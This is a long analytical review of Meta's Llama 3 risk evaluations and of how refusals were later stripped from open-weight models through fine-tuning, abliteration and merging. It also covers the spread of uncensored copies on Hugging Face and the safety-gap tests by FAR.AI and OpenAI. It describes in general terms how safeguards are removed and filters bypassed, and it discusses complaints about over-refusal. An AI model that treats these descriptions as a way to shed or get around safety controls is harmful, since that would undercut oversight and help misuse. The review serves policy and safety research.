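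The Llama Team found no significant uplift overall, nor when it analysed the 70B and 405B models or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that there was a "low risk that release of Llama 3 models will increase ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological weapons. It mentions a preliminary study to check that the sample would be large enough, but it doesn't report how many teams took part or what they scored, so readers can't tell how small a benefit the main study could have detected.

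Refusals could have had a large effect on this study. If a model refuses to discuss a step, the team using it has only the internet for that step, like the control team. The two groups could then score about the same even if the model could have helped a lot without its refusals. Volkov had already measured a large gap between Llama 3 70B with and without its refusals on requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

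The effect in Meta's study would probably have been smaller than that gap suggests. A plan involves many ordinary questions about chemistry, equipment and logistics, and participants could reword questions the model declined. The Llama Team does not report how often the models refused, so nobody outside Meta can estimate how much difference the refusals made.

Meta may have used helpful-only models for the weapons study, rather than the released chat model, without saying so. The Llama Team's description of the phishing test doesn't mention helpful-only models either, and only Wan and colleagues report that the test used them. If Meta also used them in the weapons study, the finding of no significant uplift is much better evidence about the downloadable weights, because the teams would have received whatever help the models could give.

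Meta's post says that outside experts helped with the study, which covered people with low and moderate skills. The post does not report a test with trained specialists, so the result does not show whether the models could help someone who already knew most of what an attack requires.

### The phishing test

In spear-phishing, an attacker writes to one particular person and tries to get them to reveal a password or install malicious software. Wan and colleagues had a language model invent victims, with jobs, interests and home regions. The model under test then talked with another model that played the victim. A judge model scored the persuasiveness of 250 test cases for each model under test, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Four people also rated ten of the cases without knowing which model had written them.

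The judge gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, an average of 3.98 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B an average of 3.52. Llama 3 70B got 2.95, Llama 3 405B got 2.60, and Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, got 1.68. The human raters scored GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 405B closer together, at 2.90 and 2.62. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama could help someone run moderately convincing phishing campaigns at scale, but was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models people could already use.

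Refusals do not explain Llama's lower scores, because the Llama models had no safety training. GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen were the ordinary public versions, so any refusals would have lowered their scores, but they still scored higher. Meta was right to test Llama without safety training, since it planned to release the weights.

The measurement is less convincing. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may not react to a suspicious message as a person would. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3 70B played both the victim and the judge, and was also one of the models tested. It judged its own attempts successful 24% of the time, and those of the larger 405B model only 14%. A model may favour its own work when grading it, although the judge's scores tended to rise and fall with human ratings.

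Removing a model's safety training is also different from making it more skilled. Gade and colleagues had expected that training a model specifically to deceive people would make a considerable difference, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this.

### Helping people to hack

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical backgrounds. The volunteers spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from finding the services running on the machine to gaining full control of it.

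The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%, but none of them completed all four phases on either machine. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefits for novices were "marginal and inconsistent".

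That conclusion is reasonable for these data, but the study could not rule out a useful benefit. The researchers list high variation between people as a limitation and say the study could detect only large effects. A 22% improvement might matter if it were real. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice could have raised their scores, while fatigue or hurry could have lowered them. Both machines came from the easier end of a public training site, and the researchers caution that uplift on harder ones could differ.

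In its post, Meta wrote that "for all of the evaluations" in its cybersecurity work, it had not detected a meaningful uplift in what attackers could do. But only this study compared people hacking with and without Llama. The other cybersecurity tests measured how well models performed by themselves or against other models, so they could not measure uplift directly.

If "unmoderated" meant only that the model had no outside filter, the model's refusals could have held the participants back in the later phases. In a separate test of explicit requests for help with cyberattacks, Llama 3 405B without a filter complied 38% of the time. It complied with 77% of requests about discovery, which includes looking around a system, but only 30% of requests about gaining higher privileges, which was the final phase of the participants' study.

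However, the volunteers did not have to tell the model they were committing a crime, and it may have been more willing to help with an exercise. In an example that Wan and colleagues give, the model answers a question about weaknesses in a printer without objecting. One experienced participant complained that the model slowed things down "by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be". This suggests that the model did not keep refusing, but we cannot tell from one comment which version Meta used.

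### Hacking without human help

In the autonomous test, a model sent commands to one computer to attack another. It received the output of each command and chose the next, for up to 100 rounds. Wan and colleagues completed 85 runs with four models, including 23 with Llama 3 405B and 20 with Llama 3 70B. They describe the agent as an unmoderated 405B model but do not say whether the 70B model was also unmoderated.

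The Llama models were good at finding services on the network but failed to use that information to gain access to the target, even though the researchers had given them a working password in the instructions. Every attempt to exploit a weakness failed, and no model completed any challenge that the researchers had classed as high-risk. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low.

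The researchers describe the model choosing unsuitable techniques and failing to write working commands. Refusals cannot explain these errors, which point to a lack of skill. The model may also have refused some steps, but the researchers do not report how many.

The researchers report a limitation that matters for open weights. They say the test did not include fine-tuning the model, giving it more tools or better ways to search documents, or building more elaborate software for planning and acting over many steps. They add that malicious users who fine-tune the model, or put more work into prompts and software, "may be more successful".

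This limitation weakens the support for another of their conclusions, that "cyberattackers are unlikely to successfully deploy autonomous cyberattack agents based on Llama 3", because an attacker with the weights can use all of those methods. The test shows that the model was poor at hacking with the instructions and software Meta gave it, but it is weaker evidence about what a skilled team could build from the same model.

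Wan and colleagues also cite Google's Naptime project, which suggests that such work could matter. The project put models inside software designed for finding security flaws and improved their results on Meta's previous benchmark by as much as 20 times. Because it tested other companies' models on small test problems, it does not show that Llama would improve as much, but it does show that a model's first score can be far below what it can achieve with better tools.

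In the last offensive test, the instruction-tuned models had to exploit flaws in very small programs. Llama 3 405B averaged 0.49, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at 0.40, which Wan and colleagues called incremental progress, not a breakthrough. Refusals could have lowered Llama's score, although many of the problems are puzzles that look harmless. The researchers used single prompts without tools and said they planned to explore better software in future work.

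### Filters around the model

To limit misuse, Meta relied heavily on filters that developers could run alongside the model. It released two with Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B model, was trained to flag harmful prompts and answers. Prompt Guard, a much smaller model with 86 million weights, checks for jailbreaks and for hidden instructions in text that an application reads. In its post, Meta described both as parts of a safety layer that developers could adapt to their own products.

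These filters can work well for developers who choose to use them. The Llama Team found that using Llama Guard on both prompts and answers cut the 405B model's violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled its refusals of harmless requests. Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set unlike its training data and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. Wan and colleagues expected that "guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments of Llama 3". Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* likewise describes Llama 3.1 as "not designed to be deployed in isolation".

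Whether this is a good answer depends on who is trying to cause harm. A company that uses Llama to read customers' emails has good reason to block hidden instructions in those emails, because they threaten the company and its customers. But someone who downloads Llama to write phishing messages is both the attacker and the deployer. Because Llama Guard is a separate program, that person can run the model without it and has no filter to bypass.

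Wan and colleagues partly recognise this. They recommend Llama Guard to cloud companies that host Llama 3 and write that it can reduce phishing through "benevolently hosted" models. They do not claim that it can stop someone who runs the model privately.

Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* makes the objection more bluntly. It calls Meta's layer of safety filters "an optional download you have to manually install" and points out that people can also remove the model's own refusals. It acknowledges that people can jailbreak closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude too, but their developers, unlike Meta, can fix a weakness or ban a user. Transformer objects to Meta presenting the filters as protection against misuse they cannot prevent. It does not conclude that releasing weights is wrong, and it allows that the benefits might outweigh the harms.

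### The Center for AI Policy's criticism

On 26 July, three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had drafted model legislation for advanced AI, criticised Meta's tests in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The group credited Meta for voluntarily testing for catastrophic risks. But as far as it could tell from the technical report, the tests "were only run on the safest version of Llama 3.1", which Meta had fine-tuned to avoid dangerous behaviour. The group called this a closed-source safety test on an open-source system.

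That claim is wrong as a description of all Meta's tests, because the phishing test used helpful-only models. The hacking studies may also have used models without refusals, depending on what "unmoderated" meant. However, the group hedged its claim and referred only to the technical report, which doesn't mention the helpful-only models. The report also doesn't state that Meta used the safety-trained version for every test.

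Meta lists the cybersecurity paper by Wan and colleagues under 23 July, so it was public before the criticism. However, the wording quoted above comes from the 6 September revision, and the July version may have been less explicit.

The Center for AI Policy also made a narrower claim that is better supported. The group wrote that it saw "no evidence" that Meta had tested whether the model could help develop biological weapons after someone had removed its guardrails. Neither paper reports such a test, and neither does Meta's post. Meta may still have run one, either as part of the published study or separately, without reporting it.

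The criticism cited a $200 cost for removing refusals from Llama 2, but that figure was already out of date. When Meta released Llama 3.1, the four papers on Llama 2-Chat had been public for about nine months, and Arditi et al. and Volkov had since removed refusals from Llama 3 models for a few dollars at most. Removing refusals was by then a known and cheap change to Meta's own models, although Meta could not have tested every method invented later.

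None of those studies had altered the new 405B model, which was harder to run. At two bytes per weight it takes up about 810 gigabytes, and the Llama Team reports that it did not fit on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. The team split it across two such machines or stored its weights less precisely to save memory. The model would have been too large for a hobbyist's home computer, but someone could have rented the hardware to run it. The 70B model needed far less memory, and it was also the better of the two Llama models in Meta's phishing test.

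## 2023 to 2026: uncensored copies of Llama on model-sharing sites

Researchers reported removing Llama 2's refusals for under $200 in October 2023, and Llama 3's for under $3 the following July. Volunteers were already uploading such altered versions of Llama to Hugging Face, where others can download them for free. By September 2025, one count found more than 4,000 listings there based on Llama. It is much harder to find out how many people use these copies, or what they use them for.

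### Why volunteers published them

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was an early publisher of uncensored models. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, he built them on Llama, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant without taking a share.

In his blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave several reasons for making uncensored models. Developers had trained many Llama-based chat models on ChatGPT's answers, so the models had picked up its refusals. Hartford thought those refusals reflected American culture and progressive politics. He wanted other countries, religions and parties to have models that suited them, and argued that they would need to start from a model that follows instructions and refuses nothing. He also wanted models that would help novelists write about murder and torture, take part in erotic role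 play and answer people who were merely curious. Finally, he appealed to ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for public chatbots to resist dangerous requests. Meta's own work gives some support to his complaint about unwanted refusals, since more safety training made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests.

But a novelist who wants a model to write a murder scene needs much less than a model that will answer anything. Once the model is public, Hartford can't limit it to novelists. He tells readers they are responsible for what they do with it.

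Hartford started from Llama's base model and trained it to follow instructions on examples that contained no refusals, so he had no safety training to remove. Better safety training in the chat version would not have stopped him. Anyone can do the same when a developer publishes base weights.

### What one published copy saves everyone else

Once someone removes a model's safety training and uploads the result, others can download it without repeating the work. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that publishers also make these models easy to run. More than half of the listings contained files in GGUF, a format designed for ordinary computers. The most common size was about 8.1 billion weights. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Many publishers also offered compressed copies that need less memory. Some original developers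 require people to log in before downloading a model, but those who upload altered copies don't have to require a login.

Some volunteers also build on each other's work by merging the weights of two or more altered models. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests was made this way.

### How Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories

Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, wrote a program to search Hugging Face for repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 keywords, including "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay". The program removed duplicates and software that does not generate text, such as image generators and speech recognisers, but kept doubtful cases. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site, from 1,303 accounts.

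Nobody checked all 8,608 models to see whether they still refused requests. A keyword such as "roleplay" could match a storytelling model that still refused them, and "freed" would match any account with "freedom" in its name. Sokhansanj acknowledges that the search also missed altered models whose publishers described them in other words.

There are probably considerably fewer separately altered models than repositories, because the same altered model can appear several times in different formats. The account with the most repositories held 1,593, or 18.5% of them, and seems to belong to one person who converts models into other formats.

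Llama was the most common starting point, with 4,386 repositories, or 51% of the total. Sokhansanj identified each model's family from its name, tags and technical description, and compared the repositories from before and after 1 March 2025:

| Family | Developer | Up to 28 February 2025 | From 1 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 3,004 (65.7%) | 1,405 (45.0%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 759 (16.6%) | 1,001 (32.1%) |
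| Gemma | Google | 194 (4.2%) | 372 (11.9%) |
| Mistral | Mistral | 168 (3.7%) | 104 (3.3%) |
| Phi | Microsoft | 158 (3.5%) | 44 (1.4%) |
| Other | various | 287 (6.3%) | 196 (6.3%) |

These counts add up to 7,692, so the percentages leave out some of the 8,608 repositories. Llama's share fell by about 20 percentage points because the number of altered Qwen and Gemma models grew faster. People kept altering Llama, publishing 1,405 repositories in just over six months, compared with 3,004 in roughly the two years before.

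The same shift happened among ordinary models. Qwen's share of all altered and adapted models on Hugging Face grew throughout 2025, according to *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an early 2026 article in the Interconnects newsletter. Llama was still the most downloaded Western family, even though Meta had stopped updating it. Later in 2026, Constellation Research quoted a Hugging Face report that counted 4.7 times as many models derived from Qwen as Llama repositories. Llama's smaller share of uncensored models therefore doesn't show that its refusals had become harder to remove.

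### How often the altered models complied

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. He used a script to choose the modified models from the main families, favouring larger and more recent ones that could run on high-end home equipment. Ten of the 20 had Qwen in their names and only three had Llama, although Llama accounted for about half of the repositories. The smallest had 14 billion weights, so the test left out the most common size.

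DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them into a set of 50. None came from AdvBench or similar benchmarks, because people who remove a model's safety training may have trained it on those questions. Some prompts asked for help with phishing or making drugs. Nearly half concerned things that Chinese rules restrict, and one of these asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence. "Unsafe" therefore covers both serious crime and political speech that is legal in most democracies.

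Sokhansanj used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to classify each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand, and GPT-5 matched those labels 99.7% of the time on whether a model had complied. Llama 3.3 70B, which Sokhansanj also tried as a judge, matched them only 68.3% of the time. The choice of judge could have changed the results considerably, though both rates measure agreement with one person's labels.

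Counting partial compliance, the unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. One unmodified model, a small DeepSeek version of Qwen, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. On requests for plainly harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

The Llama derivatives were among the least compliant of the modified models. Sokhansanj suggests that Llama's original safety training may have been unusually strong, but the results for Qwen count against this explanation. Unmodified Qwen models refused more often than unmodified Llama, yet some modified Qwen models were among the most compliant. The test also didn't compare any Llama model before and after modification, because the unmodified model was Llama 3.1 70B and none of the modified ones came directly from it. A poor method of removing refusals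 or a different starting model could explain the Llama derivatives' lower scores.

These figures measure the models' willingness to answer. A vague reply could count as partial compliance, and nobody checked whether technical instructions would work. Sokhansanj writes that the altered models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but the study did not test general ability. Its closest evidence is that only 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense. The before-and-after exam scores in the 2023 and 2024 research support the claim better.

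The 80.0% and 19.2% figures come from the October 2025 article. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice about it in the same journal on 14 January 2026. Drexel University's catalogue entry for the notice lists no corrected figures, but it has no summary either, so it is unclear from the entry whether any of the numbers changed.

### Uncensored models in cybercrime

Keyword searches miss models whose publishers do not advertise them as uncensored. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find such models by tracing how models were related. A model trained on a data set known to be full of harmful answers is probably uncensored, even if its publisher doesn't mention refusals in the description. A compressed copy of an uncensored model is probably uncensored too.

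Lin and colleagues drew these relationships as a network of 17,104 models on Hugging Face and the data sets behind them. They used other methods to label 1,218 of the models as uncensored, along with 89 uncensored data sets and 82 censored ones. A machine-learning program then used those labels to classify the rest of the network, which gave a count of 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers checked 84 of these at random, and all were uncensored. That makes a large number of false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

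Their definition is much broader than Sokhansanj's. It covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded model they mention, with more than 19 million downloads, is an unmodified base model from Mistral. The 11,598 figure is therefore not a count of models whose safety training someone removed.

Lin and colleagues also searched seven directories of AI tools for products that use these models. They found 188 web applications, 52 of which ran on uncensored models, and another 229 applications on GitHub. The services offered sexual role play and stories, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

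The researchers also read three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. Experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. This is the study's most direct link to crime, because people on criminal forums were discussing using these models themselves.

The study by Lin and colleagues does not show how much crime the models caused. Unrestricted chat and sexual fiction about adults are legal in many countries, although the researchers found that some of the role play involved child sexual abuse material. An advertisement for a hacking service does not show that anyone used it successfully, and none of the study's totals counts victims or completed attacks. The main totals also do not separate Llama from other model families, so they cannot show how much of the activity depended on Meta's releases.

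### Removing Llama 3.3's refusals in under ten minutes

In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety company Alice, tried removing the refusals from Llama 3.3, a later Meta model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that this took less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss.

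The Financial Times experiment is less thorough than those in the research papers. The article doesn't give the model's size or Llama's refusal rate before or after the change, and nobody reports having specialists check the answers. It is better evidence about who can remove the safety training, because the Financial Times needed only a public tool, while Volkov had relied on private sets of examples.

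The tool automates "abliteration", which is what volunteers call the kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described in June 2024. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, also from May 2026, reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. By then, abliterated models outnumbered those altered in other ways, according to a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

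Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These counts are his own and cover all model families, so the Llama share could be small. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Weidmann's reasons resemble Hartford's. He told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that he did not want a few large companies deciding what was acceptable. He also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, this would lock in their power.

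### What the download counts measure

The available counts measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | models without safeguards, including base models | 11,598 | 25 models with more than 1 million each |
| NPR, May 2026 | abliterated models on Hugging Face | more than 6,000 | no figure |
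| Weidmann, May 2026 | models made with his tool | more than 3,500 | 13 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count many models twice. They also cover models from all developers, and none has a separate download total for Llama.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Interconnects explains that Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's stored files as a download, and calls the count "a very noisy metric". Someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer each day may download it again each time. Sokhansanj makes the same point and adds that the site does not publish downloads per person. The total could also be too low, since 837 of the 8,608 repositories had no download figure and people can share copies elsewhere.

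All these repositories together had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single unaltered Qwen model. Twenty accounts were responsible for 85.8% of the repositories' downloads.

There is little evidence of how people use these models after downloading them, because neither Meta nor Hugging Face can see what people ask a model on their own machines. NPR found only anecdotes about misuse. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls. None of these accounts identifies Llama or shows that the model's help made a difference.

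The same article lists legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Download counts don't show whether people used the models for such purposes or misused them. A low count would not prove that the models were harmless, because a capable criminal needs only one copy.

### Licences and takedowns

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama forbids uses such as writing malware and committing fraud. Qi and colleagues based their 2023 tests partly on the categories it prohibits. Meta can object to these uses under the policy, but only if it learns of them.

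Licence breaches seem to be common. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the uncensored models behind the web applications were being used in ways that violated their licences. That figure covers licences from all developers, including people who had adapted someone else's model, so it does not measure how often Meta's licences were breached.

Meta sent takedown requests after the first Llama leaked in 2023. Neither Sokhansanj nor the news reports of May 2026 mention Meta doing the same for an uncensored derivative, though it may have acted privately. When the Financial Times asked about its findings, Meta declined to comment, while Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

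Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models to Hugging Face violates the site's content policy, but that the site acts only when users report a model. The thousands of abliterated models still listed in 2026 are consistent with this account. GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

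Stricter rules could make altered models harder to find. Because 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, a site could affect much of the supply by dealing with a few people, and Sokhansanj sees this concentration as an opportunity for community rules. But removing a listing does not delete the copies people already have. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models from Hugging Face on at least one of five other platforms. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available if sites began removing abliterated models.

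Meta has much more control before it publishes the weights than after. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Meta assesses its open models' capabilities before release, and that it withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough.

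## 2025: testing what a model can do once its refusals are gone

Meta's published accounts of Llama 3.1 do not report testing whether the models could help with biological weapons once their refusals were removed. In the summer of 2025, two groups published tests of this kind. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, removed the refusals from Llama 3 models and compared them with the originals. OpenAI did the same with one of its own models before releasing the weights, and also trained it to be better at biology and hacking. In both groups' biology tests, the altered models produced very different results from the released versions.

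### Three measurements of Llama 3

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 chat models at five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning and, separately, by the weight edit Arditi and colleagues had described. They took the same three measurements before and after.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Each has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers counted the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. A model could therefore score well even if it would have written a refusal, which keeps this measurement separate from the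 next one.

For compliance, they used 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge decided whether the model had complied. They also had another language model grade answers to 100 trivia questions, to see whether removing the refusals had damaged the model's writing. The biology results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Hazardous knowledge: original / fine-tuned / edited | Compliance: original / fine-tuned / edited | Quality of text: original / fine-tuned / edited |
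|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 / 57 / 56 | 2 / 58 / 67 | 80 / 58 / 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 / 67 / 66 | 3 / 70 / 85 | 89 / 74 / 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 / 73 / 74 | 0 / 73 / 98 | 93 / 70 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 / 82 / 82 | 39 / 81 / 100 | 96 / 85 / 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 / 82 / 82 | 18 / 78 / 99 | 97 / 84 / 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 / 85 / no result | 3 / 80 / no result | 97 / 92 / no result |

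Knowledge scores hardly changed in any row. Meta's safety training had changed whether the models answered, but not what they knew about biology, at least as far as WMDP can measure. The chemistry and computer security results show the same pattern.

Fine-tuning made the text worse, especially in the smaller models, while the weight edit barely affected it. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might therefore underestimate how useful an altered 8B model could be.

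Dombrowski and colleagues stored the 405B model's weights at lower precision so that they could alter it on one machine with eight H100 processors. They could not apply the weight edit to the compressed model, which is why the last row has gaps.

They also tested whether fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals by accident. After fine-tuning on examples that contained only safe answers, the 8B model complied with 86% of the biological weapons requests, up from 0%. Qi and colleagues had seen a much smaller effect from harmless training on Llama 2, though they used different requests and stricter scoring.

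### The gap between the original and the altered model

To combine the measurements, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two of them:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this product rises when the refusals are gone. For the fine-tuned models, the rounded biology scores give:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
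| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but both 70B models have a smaller gap than the 8B. The 70B models complied more often to begin with, so removing their refusals made less difference. The middle column is a better guide to the risk from downloadable weights, and its values rise with model size, apart from a small difference between the two 70B models.

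The first column shows the results a developer gets by testing only the released versions. By that measure, the 405B model looks about as harmless as the 1B model, although it has far more knowledge of biology.

These numbers are also relevant to Meta's 2024 weapons study, in which teams planned an attack with the 70B or 405B model. If Meta used the released versions, the 405B model would probably have refused most explicit questions about weapons, while the 70B would have answered a fair number.

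Dombrowski and colleagues write that developers typically test only the safety-trained version of a model before release, citing Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example. Meta's phishing test is an exception because it used helpful-only models.

### Why a multiple-choice score is only a proxy

Even the 1B model scored more than twice what guessing would give, but that does not make it a useful assistant to a bioterrorist. Recognising the right answer among four options is easier than writing a correct procedure, and much easier than working out why an experiment has failed.

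Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a set of realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but they knew of none, and publishing one could help an attacker. By multiplying accuracy by compliance, they assume that a model that gets 80% of the harmless questions right would also be right about 80% of the time when it complies with a dangerous request. They point out that this would overstate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions. It could also understate the danger from an attacker who has search tools or trains the model further, since the test included neither.

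In their summary, the researchers list other limits, including the small data sets and their use of only two ways of removing refusals. The study shows clearly that refusals were hiding knowledge, but it can't show how much that knowledge would help anyone.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, which Meta later used as a comparison in its assessments. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested altered versions before release because it could not withdraw the model afterward.

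In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. Its two aims were to stop the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Gade and colleagues had asked for tests of both kinds in 2023. OpenAI used the reinforcement learning methods it uses for its own products, gave the models tools such as a web browser, and did not release the altered weights.

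The hypothetical attacker had machine-learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker was far better equipped than the hobbyist with $2.50 in Volkov's study.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High", a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To see how much the release would add to what people could already get, Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model the company had judged below High.

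### What the altered gpt-oss could do

The biology results depended heavily on refusals. On one test, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

The altered model still scored below the experts on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

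Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models. Their comparison probably overstates the increase, because they did not give the Chinese models the same malicious fine-tuning, which would likely have raised those models' scores.

In hacking, by contrast, training raised scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error. In these challenges, a competitor breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tested the models on larger simulated networks, where every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

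The original gpt-oss had never refused in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its results. It failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, using tools incorrectly and abandoning promising approaches. Wan and colleagues had described similar failures in Llama 3. That makes it a little more plausible that Llama did poorly at autonomous hacking because it lacked the skill, whatever Meta meant by "unmoderated".

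Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. If that holds for other models, a developer could find much of the hidden capability without the expensive second stage. But the result comes from one model, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

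### METR's review

OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold, so the outside review matters. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the method before release and published an account in October 2025. It looked at an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks, and records from a trial of the method on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

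METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out five of those six and partly addressed the sixth. One concerned the protocol test, which had been overestimating performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. In another, METR asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. The published paper includes results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed.

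OpenAI only partly met the request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

This weakens the comparison with o3. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests. A model that scores just below o3 could therefore also be just below the threshold, and outsiders can't check where that threshold is.

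For all 17 recommendations the counts differ slightly. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while the categories in METR's table add up to eight.

The review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

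### What such a test costs, and what it misses

The simpler kind of test is cheap for a company that makes large models. Removing the refusals required only one eight-processor machine, even for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer may not have to remove anything, since it can keep a helpful-only version from before the safety training. Meta had such versions of Llama 3 for its phishing test. The main expense is then running the dangerous-capability tests a second time, which is costly if they involve human volunteers.

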